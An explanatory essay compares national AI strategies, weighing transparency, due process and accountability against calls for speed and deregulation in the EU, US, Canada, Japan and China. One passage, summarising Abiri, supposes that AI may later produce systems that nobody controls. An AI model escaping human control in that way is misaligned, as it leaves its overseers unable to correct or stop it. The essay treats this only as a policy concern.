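# Transparency, Due Process and Accountability as a National AI Strategy

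## What the question means

A national AI strategy is a government's stated plan for how its country will build, use and govern artificial intelligence. These plans vary widely and can include research money, public computing centres, training programmes, purchasing rules for government agencies, voluntary guidance and binding law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the European Union and treats each plan as a portfolio, because a reader who looks only at the best-known law can miss the strengths and gaps in the rest.

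Democracies disagree about how much of the portfolio should consist of duties. Some scholars and governments hold that a democracy competes best through its institutions: rules anyone can read, decisions people can challenge, and officials and companies that answer for their errors. Others hold that such duties take time and money that a technology leader cannot spare. President Donald Trump took the latter view in a June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which attributes the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Congress has not settled the matter. In September, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson asked the AI companies to regulate themselves and warned that the country would lose its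 edge over China under a moratorium. Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for immediate legislation.

### Transparency, due process and accountability

Transparency is a duty to publish, or to tell a regulator, how people make, test and use an AI system, or how they reach a decision about one. A typical example is the published safety framework, in which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) states which dangers it tests for, which results would lead it to hold a model back, and who in the company decides. A law that requires such a document must specify which companies it covers, and several laws do this by the amount of computation used in training. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines "high-performance" AI partly by a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

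Due process means notice, reasons, a hearing and review by an independent body when someone uses power against a person or a company. If a welfare agency's software rejects a claim for disability benefit, due process requires the agency to tell the claimant that software took part in the decision, give reasons she can dispute, hear her answer, and accept the ruling of a tribunal that can overturn the result. Canada's federal government has bound itself to much of this through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive, described in Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, requires notice before an automated decision, an explanation of it, and recourse.

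Accountability means an identifiable party must answer for harm or a broken rule, through audit, penalty, liability or dismissal. A regulator holds a developer accountable when it fines the developer for ignoring the developer's own safety framework. A court does the same when it orders a software supplier to pay damages to a patient injured by its product.

A country can have transparency, due process or accountability without the other two, though politicians tend to name them together. Idaho, for example, has unusually full transparency under a state law that opens all records about certain criminal justice algorithms to public inspection, auditing and testing. In *Challenges of Implementing AI With "Democratic Values"*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) saw few signs that the civil society groups best placed to use the law had the resources to do so. He compares this sort of disclosure to giving airline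 passengers the aircraft's blueprints and leaving them to judge whether it is fit to fly. The right to inspect records does not by itself give a defendant a hearing or hold anyone accountable for a mistake.

Due process can also exist without transparency or accountability. The benefits claimant may win her appeal in a closed hearing and receive her money, but the public learns nothing about the software's error rate, nobody at the agency faces a penalty, and the same software scores the next claim. Accountability can exist without transparency, as when a company settles a damages suit on confidential terms, which compensates the victim but leaves other buyers uninformed. It can also exist without due process, as when a minister punishes a company without giving it reasons or a hearing.

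Transparency also varies by audience. O'Shaughnessy contrasts two government lists. The United States publishes an inventory of the AI that federal agencies use, but it doesn't cover private companies. China's algorithm registry does cover companies, but many of its details go only to the government, and he expects the registry to increase the state's power over those companies. Both lists count as transparency, so a claim that transparency helps or harms a country needs to specify who can see what.

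### Whom the rules bind, and when

Some rules bind the state and others bind companies. Canada's directive applies to federal agencies, but not to a private bank that uses similar software to refuse loans. American federal agencies must manage the risks of the "high-impact" AI they use and stop using systems whose risks they cannot reduce. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to private companies that sell AI for sensitive uses. Giving benefits claimants a right of appeal takes up officials' time but places almost no burden on frontier developers. Requiring developers to publish safety tests burdens them without helping those claimants.

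Rules may also govern how the state uses its power over AI companies. That power is rule-bound when officials exercise it under published, reviewable rules, and discretionary when they decide case by case. The Just Security essay proposes this distinction as a better way to sort countries than the usual scale from heavy to light regulation. The United States looks permissive on the usual scale but discretionary on the essay's, because its executive can press companies hard through purchasing and export decisions that the companies can contest only afterwards, in court.

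The American testing scheme for new models shows why the distinction matters, because a scheme can impose few formal requirements and still leave a company unsure what officials expect of it. The order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, as the law firm Taft noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and points out that outsiders could not tell which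 models it covered.

Rules also differ in when they apply. Ex ante rules require a company to test, document, publish or obtain permission before it releases a product. Ex post rules provide remedies, chiefly damages and penalties, after harm has occurred. Ex ante duties range from posting a document on a website to waiting for a licence, so an objection to licensing does not necessarily apply to disclosure. Ex post rules appear to cost companies less because most never face a claim, but they work only if victims can prove what went wrong. The European Commission once proposed an AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, that would have let courts order companies to disclose information about a system during a lawsuit. This would have used transparency to support accountability, but only for people the system may have harmed.

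Open governance concerns whether people can read the rules and challenge decisions made under them. It has little to do with open-source or "open-weight" AI, whose developers let anyone download a model and run or alter it. Chinese companies release open models such as Kimi, though their government withholds much of its algorithm registry from the public. An American company may publish its safety tests in full but keep its model on its own servers. Open governance could even limit open software, for example if a legislature restricted the release of dangerous models through a public rule that courts can review.

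### Three meanings of innovation

"Innovation" covers at least three activities, each measured differently. Frontier innovation means building more capable AI models than anyone has built, and is measured by the best models' scores on tests of ability. Entry means founding and funding new firms and products, and is measured by the number of start-ups and the money they raise. Adoption is the spread of AI into use by firms, governments and the public, and is measured by the share of businesses or people who use it.

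Governments have different goals for AI. In the Just Security comparison, the United States' main goal is to keep its technological leadership, Canada's is to build trust while speeding up adoption, and Japan's is to revive its economy. The comparison describes failure to adopt AI as Japan's main fear. Trump's order lists AI innovation and AI adoption as separate aims.

A hypothetical rule might require a company to pay an independent laboratory $2 million to test a general AI model, wait 60 days for the results, and publish them before selling the model to hospitals. Such a test is part of what specialists call assurance, the independent testing, audit and incident reporting that let a buyer or a regulator rely on a system.

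The fee would hardly matter to a frontier developer, but the wait would. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. If only American companies had to wait, a 60-day delay would use up between a quarter and two thirds of that lead in the hospital market. Their researchers could keep training the next model in the meantime, so the rule would delay release more than research.

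For a start-up that has raised $10 million, the fee is a fifth of that money, and the company must also pay two months of salaries without sales, so some founders would pick another market.

The hospitals may be better off. Suppose 500 of them want the model and each would otherwise spend $50,000 checking it, for a total of $25 million. The more cautious ones would not buy it. With one published report, hospitals can skip much of that work and more of them may buy, provided that the laboratory has tested for the failures hospitals worry about and that hospitals believe its results.

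So the same rule slows frontier releases, makes it harder for new firms to enter the market and helps adoption, and small changes in drafting can change these effects. Exempting small firms would remove the start-up's fee, but hospitals would then have no report on its product and might buy from a larger rival. A ten-day wait would suit the frontier developer but wouldn't change the start-up's fee.

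### What would show that a rule slowed innovation

The effect of a rule is the difference between what happened under it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate it, and most of the dispute over evidence is about what they base the estimate on.

The crudest method compares the years before a rule with the years after. It fails badly in AI because so much else changes at once. Prabhakar and colleagues report that the price of querying a model of constant ability fell by a factor of more than 280 in the two years to late 2024. A drop that large would have multiplied AI products under almost any law. So even if the number of products grew after a law took effect, the law may have slowed that growth.

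A better method looks for a similar group that the rule left alone. Suppose that a law covers large firms and exempts small ones, and that each group released ten products in the year before it. A year later the covered firms release 14 and the exempt firms 18. The covered firms did more than before, yet they grew by four products while the exempt firms grew by eight. If both groups would otherwise have grown alike, the law cost the covered firms four products:

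(14 − 10) − (18 − 10) = −4

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. Researchers can make that assumption more plausible by checking that the groups moved in parallel in earlier years, but they cannot prove it. The estimate can also mislead when activity moves from one group to the other. Perhaps each group would have released 16 products without the law, and two projects moved from covered firms to exempt ones. The estimate is still minus four, though the covered firms lost only two products and the country lost none.

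Companies also act before a rule applies. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Any effect those duties have had so far must have come from companies anticipating them, for example by hiring lawyers early or by redesigning or dropping products. A study that counts costs only from the date a rule applies will miss any costs incurred earlier.

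Two weaker kinds of evidence are common in this debate. Compliance costs show a burden, but a firm may pay for an audit and still release the same product on the same day. A company's announcement that it has held a product back from a market shows a delay, but the company may have several reasons for the delay and an interest in stressing one of them. Those who claim that rules speed adoption by building trust must also show what adoption would have been without the rules. A rule that delays a faulty product slows innovation in a sense, but few people would regret that delay.

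Comparisons between countries are the most common evidence and among the weakest. There are few countries to compare, and they differ in nearly everything that matters to AI. American private investment in AI reached $109.1 billion in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. Countries also differ in their access to advanced chips, electricity, skilled workers and large home markets. With so few cases, the conclusion depends on which countries are compared. The United States has lighter AI legislation than the EU and more private investment, which suggests that rules do harm. But the United Kingdom has no general AI statute either, and it attracted about 4% as much investment as the United States. China imposed binding duties on AI providers in 2022 and 2023, and its best systems still came within months of the best American ones.

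A country's economy may also shape its AI rules. Just Security attributes Japan's permissive AI law to an ageing society and two decades of economic stagnation, so a researcher who found slow growth alongside light rules there would be seeing a cause of the rules, not their effect. The EU delayed parts of its law partly because of pressure over Europe's competitiveness. Rules can also affect what companies do in other countries. Companies sometimes apply EU standards worldwide to avoid running two systems, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels Effect. When they do, researchers can no longer use the United States to see what happens without the European rule.

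It is hard even to say which country regulates more, because statutes, duties and penalties do not always occur together. Japan's national AI statute has no fines, for example, while Singapore has detailed guidance that nobody has to follow. Prabhakar and colleagues score what policies provide on paper and say they do not estimate enforcement or outcomes. Comparing firms or products that a rule covers with similar ones in the same country that it does not cover leaves fewer of these differences to account for.

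### Five approaches in December 2026

AI rules in the United States remain divided between the federal government and the states. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that California and New York have laws on frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would have overridden, or "preempted", some state AI laws for a time. In China, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the state by 31 October 2026, according to a notice from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported that the authorities also stepped up enforcement of labelling rules for AI-generated content during the year.

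| Jurisdiction | How it governs AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A binding AI Act with fines; many duties already apply, and the high-risk rules follow in 2027 and 2028 | European Parliament Research |
| United States | No comprehensive federal statute; executive orders, purchasing and export powers, and a patchwork of state laws | Just Security |
| Canada | Binding rules for federal agencies' automated decisions; mostly voluntary measures for companies | Just Security |
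| Japan | A promotion law under which the government can advise, request information and name offenders, but not fine them | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| China | No single AI law; companies register public-facing services with the state and label synthetic content | Prabhakar and colleagues |

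## The case for building AI strategy on open institutions

Supporters argue that open institutions could make a country better at AI, as well as fairer, in four ways. Accountability earns public trust, and people who trust AI use it more. Predictable law attracts investment. Open scrutiny finds errors early, when they cost less to fix. Independent assurance persuades foreign buyers who would not accept a state's certificate for its own country's products. Each of these effects depends on different facts, so disproving one would not disprove the others.

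### Accountability, trust and adoption

Canada has built its national AI plan on the idea that trust leads to adoption. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the plan, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026 (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). In the full text, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, ministers call trust the "north star". They reason that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. They say trust requires modern privacy and online safety laws, strong safety testing and secure government systems.

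About 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60% to use it by 2034. To build trust, it promises a "Trusted AI" certificate for products, work on labelling AI-generated content, new privacy and online safety laws, and C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study risks and evaluate models. It promises far more money for adoption and industry, including C$500 million to help small firms finance AI tools, another C$500 million for regional adoption schemes, C$700 million for affordable computing power, and a C$500 million fund that can buy stakes in AI companies. If adoption rises, researchers will struggle to tell whether trust or subsidies caused it.

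Accountability can increase AI use by building trust only if distrust is what keeps people from using AI and accountability can reduce it. The Government of Canada calls low trust and low literacy "the binding constraints", and cites a survey that ranked the country 42nd of 47 for trust in AI. Yet it also reports that 78% of the firms that have not adopted AI do not see how it would benefit their goods or services, which ministers describe as a "translation problem". Certifying that AI is safe would do little to persuade these firms to adopt it.

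The plan also relies on trust before it makes companies accountable. The Just Security essay praises the Canadian approach but acknowledges that the government has named no clear oversight authority and has no specific means of enforcement against private firms. The essay expects companies to comply voluntarily while the public and the government are watching, but warns that compliance could break down as commercial pressure grows. Parliament may fill part of this gap with two bills the government introduced in the same month, one on privacy and one to keep children under 16 off social media (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies*). Opposition Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page strategy "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*.

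### Predictable law and investment

An investor who backs an AI product has to guess what officials will allow when it is ready. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 million on a product and sees a one-in-five chance that officials will block it after launch, making the investment worthless. Its expected loss is $2 million. A published rule that removed this risk would leave the company better off only if compliance cost less than that. So predictable law attracts investment only when the rules are stable and specific enough to plan around, and when complying with them costs less than the uncertainty they remove.

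An August 2026 essay in Just Security ranks four jurisdictions by how close they come to this, based on how each exercises power over AI, whether it publishes its criteria, and when people can have a decision reviewed. The European Union is at the rule-bound end, with public, binding obligations and review built in before a system goes into use. Canada is next to it because federal agencies follow published procedures and offer recourse, though the essay adds the qualification "where it governs". Japan is in the middle because its officials rely on guidance, with moderately clear criteria and limited recourse. The United States is at the discretionary end because it issues ad hoc directives instead of publishing criteria, and allows review only after the fact.

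The ranking measures how well a state uses its power, not how much it governs, so Canada can share the top with the EU while leaving its AI companies largely alone. Rules that bind only federal agencies give an investor in a Toronto start-up little predictability. Published rules can also change, as when the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk systems.

"Transparency, Due Process and Accountability as a National AI Strategy" accepts that European law imposes heavy compliance costs and slows innovation, and it does not promise that its approach will bring more investment. It favours rule-bound power because competition tempts both governments and companies to give safety too little weight, and officials can drop informal guidance just when the stakes are highest. The essay argues that only public rules with independent enforcement can make a powerful actor show restraint against its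 own interest. Its greatest concern is artificial general intelligence (AI that could match or exceed people across most tasks), and it concedes that none of the four jurisdictions governs that risk seriously.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), by a law professor at Peking University, supports the investment claim more directly. The paper cites the "regulatory sandbox" of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which lets firms test new financial products under supervision. The sandbox cut the time to market by 40% compared with the regulator's standard process, and participating firms' funding rose by 15%. This is good evidence that firms do better under a helpful regulator than a slow one, but it doesn't compare regulated firms with unregulated ones, because firms outside the sandbox are regulated too.

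Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth in digital assets, a market that includes cryptocurrencies. He presents it among early data on AI rules, but crypto investors may want clarity because regulators could outlaw the asset altogether, a risk that few AI products face. That leaves little direct evidence that predictable law draws money into AI.

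### Open scrutiny and aviation's near misses

Outsiders who can see how a developer built and tested a model may notice dangers that its staff missed or preferred to ignore. *Democracy in the Dark* (Kwon, 2025) compares the necessary disclosures to nutrition labels. A developer would describe a model's intended uses, broad sources of data, test results and known hazards without publishing its code, and makers of riskier models would disclose more. Kwon, a policy analyst at the Center for AI Policy, argues that government agencies could then identify security threats early. He adds that secrecy makes legislators more likely to overreact. Few people understood the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis, and legislators responded with reforms that many in the industry considered too strict.

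Disclosure helps correct errors early only if the published material reveals them, someone has the skill and money to read it, and the developer acts on what readers find. Idaho's open records on criminal justice algorithms show how this process can stall when few groups can afford to use the records. Attackers also read disclosures, so a detailed account of a model's weaknesses is worth publishing only if it helps defenders more than attackers.

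In *Assuring Intelligence*, Vinh Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites civil aviation as proof that openness about failure can be beneficial. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently and publishes its analyses, while the Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports of near misses and protects the people who file them. These reports can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone. Nguyen argues that these institutions made risks measurable and that foreign airlines adopted American safety standards because their insurers and partners demanded it.

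No federal system tracks AI failures across industries in the same way. Independent researchers run the AI Incident Database, which recorded more than 360 incidents in 2025. Nguyen wants the government to create a voluntary repository under an independent board in the Department of Commerce, separate from the agencies that enforce the law. Under this proposal, Congress would shield companies from liability so they could report failures without fear of punishment.

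This proposal gives up some accountability to gain transparency. Companies would tell the board about failures because their reports could not lead to penalties, but the trust channel relies on the public seeing companies held accountable for failures. Congress could reconcile the two by protecting only the report and leaving victims free to sue on other evidence. Nguyen does not say how far this protection should extend.

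AI failures may also be harder to learn from than near misses in aviation. A pilot usually knows when two aircraft have come too close, but a patient whose insurer's software wrongly refuses a claim may never learn that software was involved. Even when investigators find the failure, they may not find its cause. In Nguyen's example, a hospital system wrongly classifies a patient as able to wait, and the investigator can see the mistake but cannot trace the reasoning that produced it.

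### Independent assurance and foreign buyers

Nguyen argues from the example of aviation that assurance can be a competitive advantage for the United States. Modern AI produces answers from statistical patterns, acts on its own, and works in ways that people cannot fully trace. A hospital board or an insurer cannot judge such a product by inspecting it, so it needs assurance from someone it trusts. The country that first provides that assurance will set the standards, and its companies will be able to charge more. To lead, a country would not need the most advanced models, he writes: "It needs only to be the one others trust." He thinks purchasing decisions over the next three years will tie buyers to suppliers for a generation.

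Much of his programme relies more on buyers than on regulators. Large companies would demand test results and audit records in their contracts, insurers would price AI risks, and accounting firms would audit AI systems as they audit accounts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set common measures. Congress would spend $50 million to $100 million a year on independent testing for defence, health and critical services.

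China already has a certification system, and Nguyen thinks it works well at home, where the government controls both supply and demand. He argues that a procurement officer abroad cannot justify spending public money based on a certificate her stakeholders do not recognise. He sees signs of a divided market in which Chinese systems win where price matters most and regulation is light, while independently tested systems sell for higher prices in health care, finance and infrastructure, and to democratic governments.

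This gives a country an edge only if buyers value independence enough to pay for it and the testers are actually independent. Nguyen concedes that those who now evaluate frontier models get most of their money from a few philanthropists and the laboratories they evaluate. Foreign governments must also accept the testers' findings, which is hard to ask while American officials keep their own framework for testing frontier models secret.

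Another gap in his argument is that it works only if Chinese products cannot earn the same approval. A German laboratory could test an open Chinese model, publish the results and sell its approval to a German hospital, which could then run the model on its own servers. The German laboratory and the Chinese developer would benefit from the trustworthy testing. American companies would keep an advantage only if testers needed something that Chinese companies would not provide, such as access to their training records and staff.

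Nguyen has three replies to the charge that assurance would burden American companies and help rivals who escape it:

- **Compliance costs come once or at intervals, while distrust compounds.** His example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages email and calendars and spread quickly in January 2026. Within days researchers found serious security flaws, along with more than 230 malicious packages in its official registry of add-ons, and some businesses have since banned it. The case shows that insecure software can lose business customers. But frontier developers release new models every few months, so a cost that recurs with each release is close to a permanent one.
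- **Companies rarely gain much by operating where rules are lax.** Nguyen says Chinese AI sells on price but cannot enter uses where liability matters. He gives no sales figures for this, and elsewhere he describes the same divide more cautiously, as an emerging pattern.
- **American airlines opposed reporting requirements and later profited from their safety records.** He does not say which requirements they opposed, or when. The precedent also fits his proposal poorly, because he wants a voluntary system for AI and the airlines, as he tells it, resisted a duty.

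### Abiri's attack on deregulation

Abiri's argument is narrower than Nguyen's. He asks whether a country that drops its AI safeguards gains the security it hopes for. He calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that this belief is correct only if three assumptions are all true: a fast-moving country can build a lasting lead, rules slow it down enough to matter, and getting ahead adds more to its security than hasty deployment takes away.

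He disputes that the American lead is durable, citing Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between their answers. The best American model's margin over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. He attributes the narrowing to cheaper computing, the open release of models, and researchers who take their know-how to new employers. These figures are old, but estimates from 2026 still put the American lead at only months.

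A short lead can also support the opposite conclusion, because the same delay uses up a larger share of it. Abiri grants that sacrificing safeguards might be rational if even a year of superiority brought decisive security benefits. So his evidence about the lead is not enough without his argument about security.

He follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford in attributing Europe's lag mainly to causes other than digital regulation, and he points to industries where better-run regulation became faster. The American drug regulator's median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the period to 2022, but even a 9.9-month review of a frontier model would take longer than the whole American lead. He also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing estimates that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms cost American banks more than $50 billion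 a year, with the heaviest burden on small banks.

Abiri is more persuasive when he rebuts the claim that democracies regulate their AI companies while China does not. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to delay its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while officials assessed its security. Most leading Chinese models were later approved within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised. Baidu's experience also shows that requiring approval before release can delay a product for months, at least when a government is new to the task.

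He describes security risks over three periods. In the near term, AI lets people mass-produce disinformation and cyberattacks. Within a few years it could help small groups make biological weapons, and later it may produce systems that nobody controls. He argues that governments need rules to limit each danger, and that if one country races ahead, its rivals will soon acquire the same capabilities. When every country drops safeguards for fear of the others, all of them become more exposed, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

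Many of the near-term rules he wants would have little effect on frontier research. Rules that require labels showing where an image came from, or that require social media companies to disclose how they rank posts, mostly apply to the people who distribute content. A government could adopt them without limiting how fast developers train models. Speed and safety conflict most over rules that hold back the release of the most capable models, because a country that adopts those rules alone still faces whatever its rivals build.

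### Democratic power-sharing

Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, starts from what citizens are owed and gives less weight to competition between countries. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) argue that technology should advance human flourishing, and that people flourish only when they have autonomy. Autonomy includes protection from interference, such as a right to privacy, and a share in governing, through votes and public office. A country could protect everyone's data and still fail this standard if a handful of executives decided how AI would change its economy and politics.

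Allen and colleagues consider transparency and accountability necessary but insufficient, because these goals protect individuals and punish wrongdoing but give society little guidance on where to steer the technology. They call their alternative "power-sharing liberalism" and give governments six tasks: limiting harm, keeping human control over new capabilities, blocking malicious users, investing in public goods, bringing experts into public service, and strengthening democracy itself. Their proposals range from publicly owned computing power, which would let agencies test models independently, to ranked-choice voting.

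They would also have a regulator license laboratories whose research is likely to produce new capabilities, and set conditions for deploying the results. This differs sharply from Nguyen's proposal, under which incident reporting would be voluntary. A reader who accepts the case for open institutions still has to choose between a reporting system that requires some paperwork from developers and a licensing system that could stop their work.

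Allen has since put democratic reform before AI rules. In *Prof. Allen*, Allen told Gultasli that the United States first needs "functional democratic governance" because money in politics and the erosion of voting rights have let small groups allied with technology companies capture its institutions. Capture is a serious problem for all four channels because a captured regulator could publish every rule and hear every appeal while writing rules that suit the largest companies. But electoral reform could take decades, and Allen also cites the EU's data protection law and AI Act as evidence that democracies can regulate technology companies now.

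### Which channels reach the frontier

The trust and foreign-buyer channels both concern adoption. They explain why a hospital, at home or abroad, might buy an AI system, but they don't directly explain how soon anyone will build a more capable one. Sales could pay for frontier research, but only if buyers choose the country's own models. Canada, for example, could reach its 60% target with American software and add little to its own frontier development.

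Predictable law could help both new firms and frontier developers raise money. It would probably help new firms more, because they can less easily afford lawyers or survive a surprise ban. Frontier developers have raised enormous sums in the United States, which Just Security ranks as the most discretionary of the four countries it compares. Frontier investment therefore does not require predictable rules, though such rules might make it cheaper.

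Open scrutiny can help frontier research most directly, because a flaw that outsiders find can show developers what to repair in the next model. But developers already test their own models, so scrutiny speeds up research only when outsiders catch what company staff would have missed and the time saved exceeds the time spent on disclosure. Kwon argues that disclosure need not hold developers back, which is a weaker claim than saying it would help them build better models sooner.

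The four channels therefore suit a country that mainly wants wider use of AI, such as Canada, better than one that mainly wants to keep a technological lead. American supporters need a further argument, such as Nguyen's that trusted products will matter more than the most capable ones, or Abiri's that a few months' lead is worth less than the safeguards a country would give up to keep it.

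## The case for putting speed first

Defenders of speed hold that a country leading in a new technology should regulate it little and late. Under the principle they often call permissionless innovation, anyone may build and sell a new product without asking officials first, and officials who want to restrict it must show that it does harm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that this approach made the United States the leader in almost every part of computing and digital commerce (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He called Europe's model "regulate-first" and America's "try-first".

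President Trump adopted much of this view in his first week back in office. In an executive order of 23 January, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he made American "global AI dominance" the aim of policy and told officials to undo measures under President Biden's AI order that stood in its way. Less than three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a statement of permissionless innovation. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological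 dominance".

The libertarian Cato Institute has continued to make this case since the November 2026 elections. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) urges legislators to limit themselves to light rules that address the main concerns.

### A lead that compounds

Speed matters most if an early lead grows. Suppose AI models double in ability every six months in both the United States and China, and American models are six months ahead. When the Chinese models score 1, the American models score 2. A year later, the scores are 4 and 8. The gap has grown from one point to four, although China is still six months behind. The lead in months can also grow if the leader's sales pay for more computing power or if its models can do research that a rival's models cannot. An early delay would then do more harm than the same delay later.

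Some Democrats share the worry. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, published by his office, Rep. Liccardo of California argues that no amount of regulation will stop AI development, and that slowing innovation will let China write the rules for the next century.

So far the American lead has instead narrowed to a matter of months. Rivals seem to catch up about as fast as the leader pulls away. That could change as AI takes over more of AI research, but that automation would also strengthen the case for rules. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the Massachusetts Democratic congresswoman Trahan (2026) names "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better successors, among the threats she wants Congress to address.

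She also says that events have debunked the China argument, because California has had a frontier AI law since January and many of the world's top AI companies remain there. This is weak evidence, because a company's location is little indication of how fast it develops AI, and a company gains nothing by moving if the law still covers it when it sells in California. Eleven months is also a short time in which to judge the law's effects.

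Thierer praises several policies from the 1990s, including the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and the Clinton administration's framework for electronic commerce. He says they brought "greater uniformity and certainty to markets". His account supports a clear national policy, and perhaps a permissive one, but it is hard to separate the effect of light rules from that of American universities, capital and a huge home market.

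### Rules written too early

Legislators who act early have to guess which dangers will matter. Londono warns against rigid rules that could stifle a technology before people understand its benefits. He also fears that a government that tightens its rules at each advance will tighten them further when stronger models arrive.

Safety rules that target the wrong risks can make products less safe. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that compulsory assessments of "catastrophic" harm could draw staff away from routine safety problems that affect more people. For example, a start-up with two safety engineers might have to assign one to write reports about weapons, leaving only the other to fix the bad medical advice its users get every day. They add that some laws make developers count a product's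 risks but not its benefits, which discourages the release of useful products that carry any risk.

Colorado's experience offers some support for waiting. Its governor signed a law against "algorithmic discrimination" and then campaigned to amend it heavily, and the legislature postponed its effective date. Thierer proposes a federal moratorium on such mandates as a "learning period".

Congress may learn little during a moratorium intended as a learning period if no law requires developers to report failures. Developers know the most about how their models fail, and they gain little by publishing it. A ban on state laws would also stop the states from trying different rules whose results others could compare. Legislators who know little about AI failures have good reason to avoid detailed technical standards, which are easy to get wrong, but their lack of knowledge is a poor reason not to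 collect accident reports.

### Fixed costs and small firms

Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size, so it weighs most on start-ups, as the $2 million test did in the hospital example. Perault and Ramaswamy build much of their case on what their firm calls "Little Tech", the start-ups and open-source developers that often have no general counsel or head of policy. Large companies can assign hundreds of lawyers to the same forms. They cite a study in which Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12% and large ones' by less than 5%. They also suspect that some established companies would welcome rules that keep challengers out. Their firm makes its money by investing in start-ups, so it has a stake in the argument, but a fixed cost still takes a larger share of a small company's budget.

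Legislators can answer by exempting small firms. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill that would put its main safety duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft's successor sets duties by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

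A revenue threshold resolves the objection for rules about frontier models. It is less effective for laws like Colorado's, which also impose procedures on businesses that merely use AI in sensitive decisions. Many of those businesses are small, and exempting them all would leave out many of the people the law was meant to protect.

### The patchwork of state laws

A start-up may be able to afford to comply with one set of AI rules but not with fifty. In his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 11 December 2025), Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and said it was hardest on start-ups. Perault and Ramaswamy report that states enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2024, when Congress passed none, and proposed more than 1,000 in their 2025 sessions.

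They also argue that some of these laws are unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily even where Congress has done nothing. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. Under a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court strikes down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. Some courts also reject laws that control business done wholly in other states. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on that ground because it set the price at which manufacturers sold insulin to wholesalers outside the state.

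New York's frontier law covers models "deployed" in New York. Perault and Ramaswamy say it could therefore reach a Texas developer that trained its model in Texas and has no customers in New York, if another company builds a New York service on the model. An open-source developer has even less control, because anyone can download its model and could easily ignore a clause forbidding use in New York.

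The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. The Court reasoned that farmers in other states could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. Compliance costs alone did not make the law invalid. A company that runs its model on its own servers can similarly offer a different version in one state or withdraw. The open-source developer has a stronger case because it has no practical way to keep its product out of a state.

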